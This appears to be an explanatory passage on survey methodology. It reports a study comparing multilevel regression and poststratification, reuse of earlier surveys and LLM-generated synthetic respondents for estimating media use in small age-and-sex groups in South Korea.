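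*Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) compares ten methods for estimating how many people in 14 groups, defined by sex and age, used services such as YouTube. The data came from a South Korean survey of media use. Kim tested each method with samples of 50 to 800 human respondents, using 200 random samples of each size.

MRP with 100 respondents was about as accurate as taking each group's own average with 384. But when the new sample had only 50 or 100 respondents, the most accurate method was to reuse the previous year's results, from 9,699 people, which gave an average error of 3.7 points. A researcher studying a minority should therefore look for an older survey of that group before simulating the group's answers.

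Kim also removed one group at a time from the human sample and tried to estimate that group's answers. The table shows the average error for the removed groups, in points.

| Method | 50 human respondents | 800 human respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers as a fixed starting estimate | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| MRP alone | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| MRP with synthetic answers as an extra predictor | 8.3 | 3.7 |

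The first method doesn't improve because it updates a group's estimate only with answers from that group, and there are none. MRP improves because it estimates the effects of age and sex from the other groups' answers. Synthetic answers helped most in MRP, which used the human data to set their weight. The bottom row uses answers from Google's Gemini. Answers from another model, EXAONE, helped much less.

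MRP's margins of error were too narrow. Intervals meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time did so 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. The test was also easier for MRP because Kim removed only one combination of sex and age at a time. When men in their twenties were missing, for example, MRP could still use data from women in their twenties. It would have less data to use if a survey missed a whole racial or religious group.

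### What each method needs and whom it helps

| Method | What it needs | Whom it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Rectification within a group | A random sample of members and many profiles | Groups whose members the model can tell apart |
| One correction for everyone | A random sample of the population | Groups for which the model's error is close to average |
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of human answers and a model that can be retrained | Groups well covered by the training survey, on similar questions |
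| Learning from many model answers | Real answers to many earlier questions | Whole populations; untested for separate groups |
| Changing identity representations | Access to the model's activations | Unknown |
| Worst-group training | Group labels and enough answers from every group | The worst-predicted group, if its answers are predictable |
| Oversampling | Money and a way to find members | The group recruited, whatever the model knows |
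| MRP | A human survey and joint population counts | Small groups that differ from others in predictable ways |

A researcher with about 50 interviews from a minority group should usually start with those answers and multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), and add a model's predictions only if they correlate with the group members' real answers. If there are no interviews, every method has to rely on information from other people or from the model.

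In Kim's study, the synthetic respondents came from personas that included nobody under 19, so synthetic 19-year-olds stood in for everyone aged 10 to 19. Their answers differed by 7 points from those of real 19-year-olds and by 12 from those of the whole age group. Kim could measure these errors only because the survey included real teenagers.
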